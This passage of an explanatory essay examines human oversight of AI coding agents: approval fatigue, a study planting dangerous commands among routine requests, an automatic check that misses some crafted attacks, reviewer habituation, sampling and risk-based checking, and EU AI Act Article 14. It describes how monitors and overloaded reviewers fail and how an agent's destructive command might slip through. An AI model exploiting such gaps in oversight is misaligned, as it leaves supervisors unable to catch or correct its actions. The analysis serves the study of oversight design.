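Reading everything would take a lot of time, however. Anthropic says that developers may face dozens or hundreds of approval decisions a day, and it found in a separate analysis that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. Over a five-day week, that is four hours a day. A user who spent 30 seconds on each of 200 requests a day would spend 100 minutes on approvals, or 42% of those four hours.

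Researchers have to plant dangerous requests to measure attention. Anthropic had an outside company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and show each one a clearly dangerous command among the ordinary requests. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. Dissanayake and colleagues found the opposite trend among programmers, but errors were common in their tasks.

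The testers worked in an artificial environment, with no code of their own to lose, so 13.6% may be too low for real projects. The decline within sessions may also be partly because testers who click through requests quickly reach the 50th sooner than those who read them, so the late group may have had a larger share of careless testers from the start.

The automatic check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89.0%). The testers caught six of the 116 it missed, so requiring both approvals would have raised the detection rate only to 89.6%. Testers might have caught more if they had seen only a few suspicious commands instead of a stream of routine ones. The comparison also leaves out the time lost when the check blocks harmless commands.

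### What changes with experience

Experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer individual steps but interrupt the agent more often. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a February 2026 Anthropic study found that new users let the agent run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Over the same range of experience, interruptions rose from 5% of turns to about 9%, according to jc-aiwiki's notes on the study.

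More interruptions suggest that these users hadn't stopped supervising. They may have switched from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something looked wrong. But a user who no longer gets approval requests has fewer other ways to object, so a rise in interruptions doesn't mean that users catch more errors overall. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), reposted by The Greek Courier, also notes that manual approval was the default, and that part of the change may simply be users adjusting the settings to their preferences as they got to know the product.

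Reviewers of finished code also approve AI-written code more often as they gain experience. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, analysed the same public reviews of AI-written code as *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, but grouped them by how many reviews the person had already done. The approval rate was 27.9% in the earliest tenth and 42.4% in the latest. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

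Yu and colleagues think habit best explains the rise in approvals, because comments per review fell by 22% over the same period. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because reviewers often comment to ask for a change. If the code got better, attentive reviewers would also approve more of it and comment less. Yu and colleagues accept that justified trust could explain part of the rise.

The delay before a review is also informative. People responded after a median of 3.9 hours in the first half of their reviews and 13.5 hours in the second half. Yu and colleagues suggest that submissions were waiting in a growing queue, although reviewers may also have been giving routine ones a lower priority. Longer reading times probably don't explain the increase.

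### When there is too much to check

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that human verification will become the main limit on how much value AI agents produce. For each task, they compare the cost of automating it with the wage a person would earn, and the cost of verifying the result with the most that anyone will pay for verification. Tasks that are cheap both to automate and to verify are safe to automate. Tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify are dangerous, and they grow more common as computing gets cheaper while human time does not.

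In their model, the cost of verifying a task is

expert's wage × time until the outcome is known / expert's experience.

Someone who approves an investment proposal may read it in an hour but wait years to learn whether the decision was right, and they remain responsible for it all that time. A programmer, by comparison, learns within moments that code doesn't compile. More experienced people check faster, but if their wages rise more than their speed does, each check costs more. Catalini and colleagues also warn that automating junior work removes the practice through which people become experts, and that an AI checker may miss the same errors as the agent it checks.

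This argument is theoretical and includes no estimates of the two costs for actual jobs. Human verification is also scarce partly by definition, because in the model, any check a machine can do, such as running a test, is execution instead of verification. In practice, every check that moves to a machine leaves the supervisor more time for the others. The argument is strongest for work with slow feedback and no good tests, and much weaker for most bug fixes.

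What happens when reviewers have too much to do is easier to describe. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes the limit as

number of items × review time per item ≤ available review time.

A supervisor with 40 hours a week can spend an hour on each of 40 items. If 80 arrive, the supervisor must leave half unread or spend only half an hour on each. If the organisation still requires a signature on all 80, some of the review will become *nominal*, meaning that the supervisor formally approves work without having time to examine it.

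Patent offices provide some evidence that overloaded reviewers approve more. Naito cites research on examiners whose promotions left them with fewer hours per application. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. So a rising approval rate can be a sign of overload, though it isn't proof.

If the work keeps growing by a constant percentage, hiring more reviewers only postpones the problem. Naito calculates that at 30% growth a year, doubling the reviewers' capacity postpones it by 2.6 years. Naito's argument is about institutions such as patent offices and journals, which can't control how much people submit. A supervisor who decides how many agents to run can start fewer, unless an employer sets output targets that no one could meet while reviewing properly.

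### Is it enough to check samples or risky steps?

Catalini and colleagues call sampling inevitable, because human reviewers can't multiply as fast as agents. Supervisors don't necessarily lose much by sampling. If they carefully check 300 randomly chosen actions and find nothing wrong, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the actions are wrong. They need about 300 checks whether the agents took 10,000 actions or a million, so the checking effort per action falls as the agents do more.

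Sampling works only if the checks are good. A supervisor who catches half of the errors can conclude only that fewer than 2% of actions are wrong. If the supervisor caught 13.6% of errors, as Anthropic's testers did, that limit would be above 7%. Some of the time that sampling saves should therefore go into making each check more thorough.

Checking a sample of actions also can't be relied on to prevent a particular disaster. Checking 300 of 10,000 actions leaves 97% unexamined, and one of those might delete a database. A supervisor can accept this risk for steps that are easy to undo, but needs a different approach for the rest.

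Supervisors can use the cost model for missed errors to decide which steps to check individually. Suppose that 1% of steps are wrong and that a two-minute check catches 70% of the wrong ones. Each check then has a 0.7% chance of catching an error, so it is worthwhile only if the loss from an error would exceed 2 / 0.007, or about 286 minutes. If errors in 50 of 1,000 steps could cause that much loss, checking just those 50 takes 100 minutes, while checking all 1,000 takes 33 hours. The supervisor can also check a random sample of the other 950.

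The method depends on identifying the risky steps correctly. A harmless-looking command may be destructive, and software that selects the steps to check may miss it. Anthropic reports that its automatic check missed 12% of a set of artificial attacks at first and 7% after improvements. Those attacks were designed to get past the check, so these rates are weak evidence of how often it misses problems in ordinary use. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

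Choosing which steps to check by their risk seems better than requiring approval at every step. Supervisors spend their time where an error would do the most harm, and people are more likely to notice problems when problems make up a larger share of what they see. But the case for this approach depends on evidence about how often the selection misses problems, which an organisation has to collect by checking some of the unselected steps.

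### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act doesn't generally require a person to approve everything an AI system does. Its Article 14, on human oversight, applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess whether people can repay a loan. Article 14 usually wouldn't cover an agent that only helps a developer write ordinary software.

Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Depending on the circumstances, the overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. The oversight measures must match the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting in which people use it. For certain systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features,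 at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date from which these requirements apply to most high-risk systems, and 2 August 2027 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, moves the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

Article 14 allows the amount of checking to depend on risk, but it sets no minimum time for a review and no maximum number of systems per person. Naito points out that such rules presuppose that reviewers have the capacity to examine what they approve. A company could give a supervisor a stop button and more agents than anyone could follow, leaving the supervisor without enough time to find out when to stop one.
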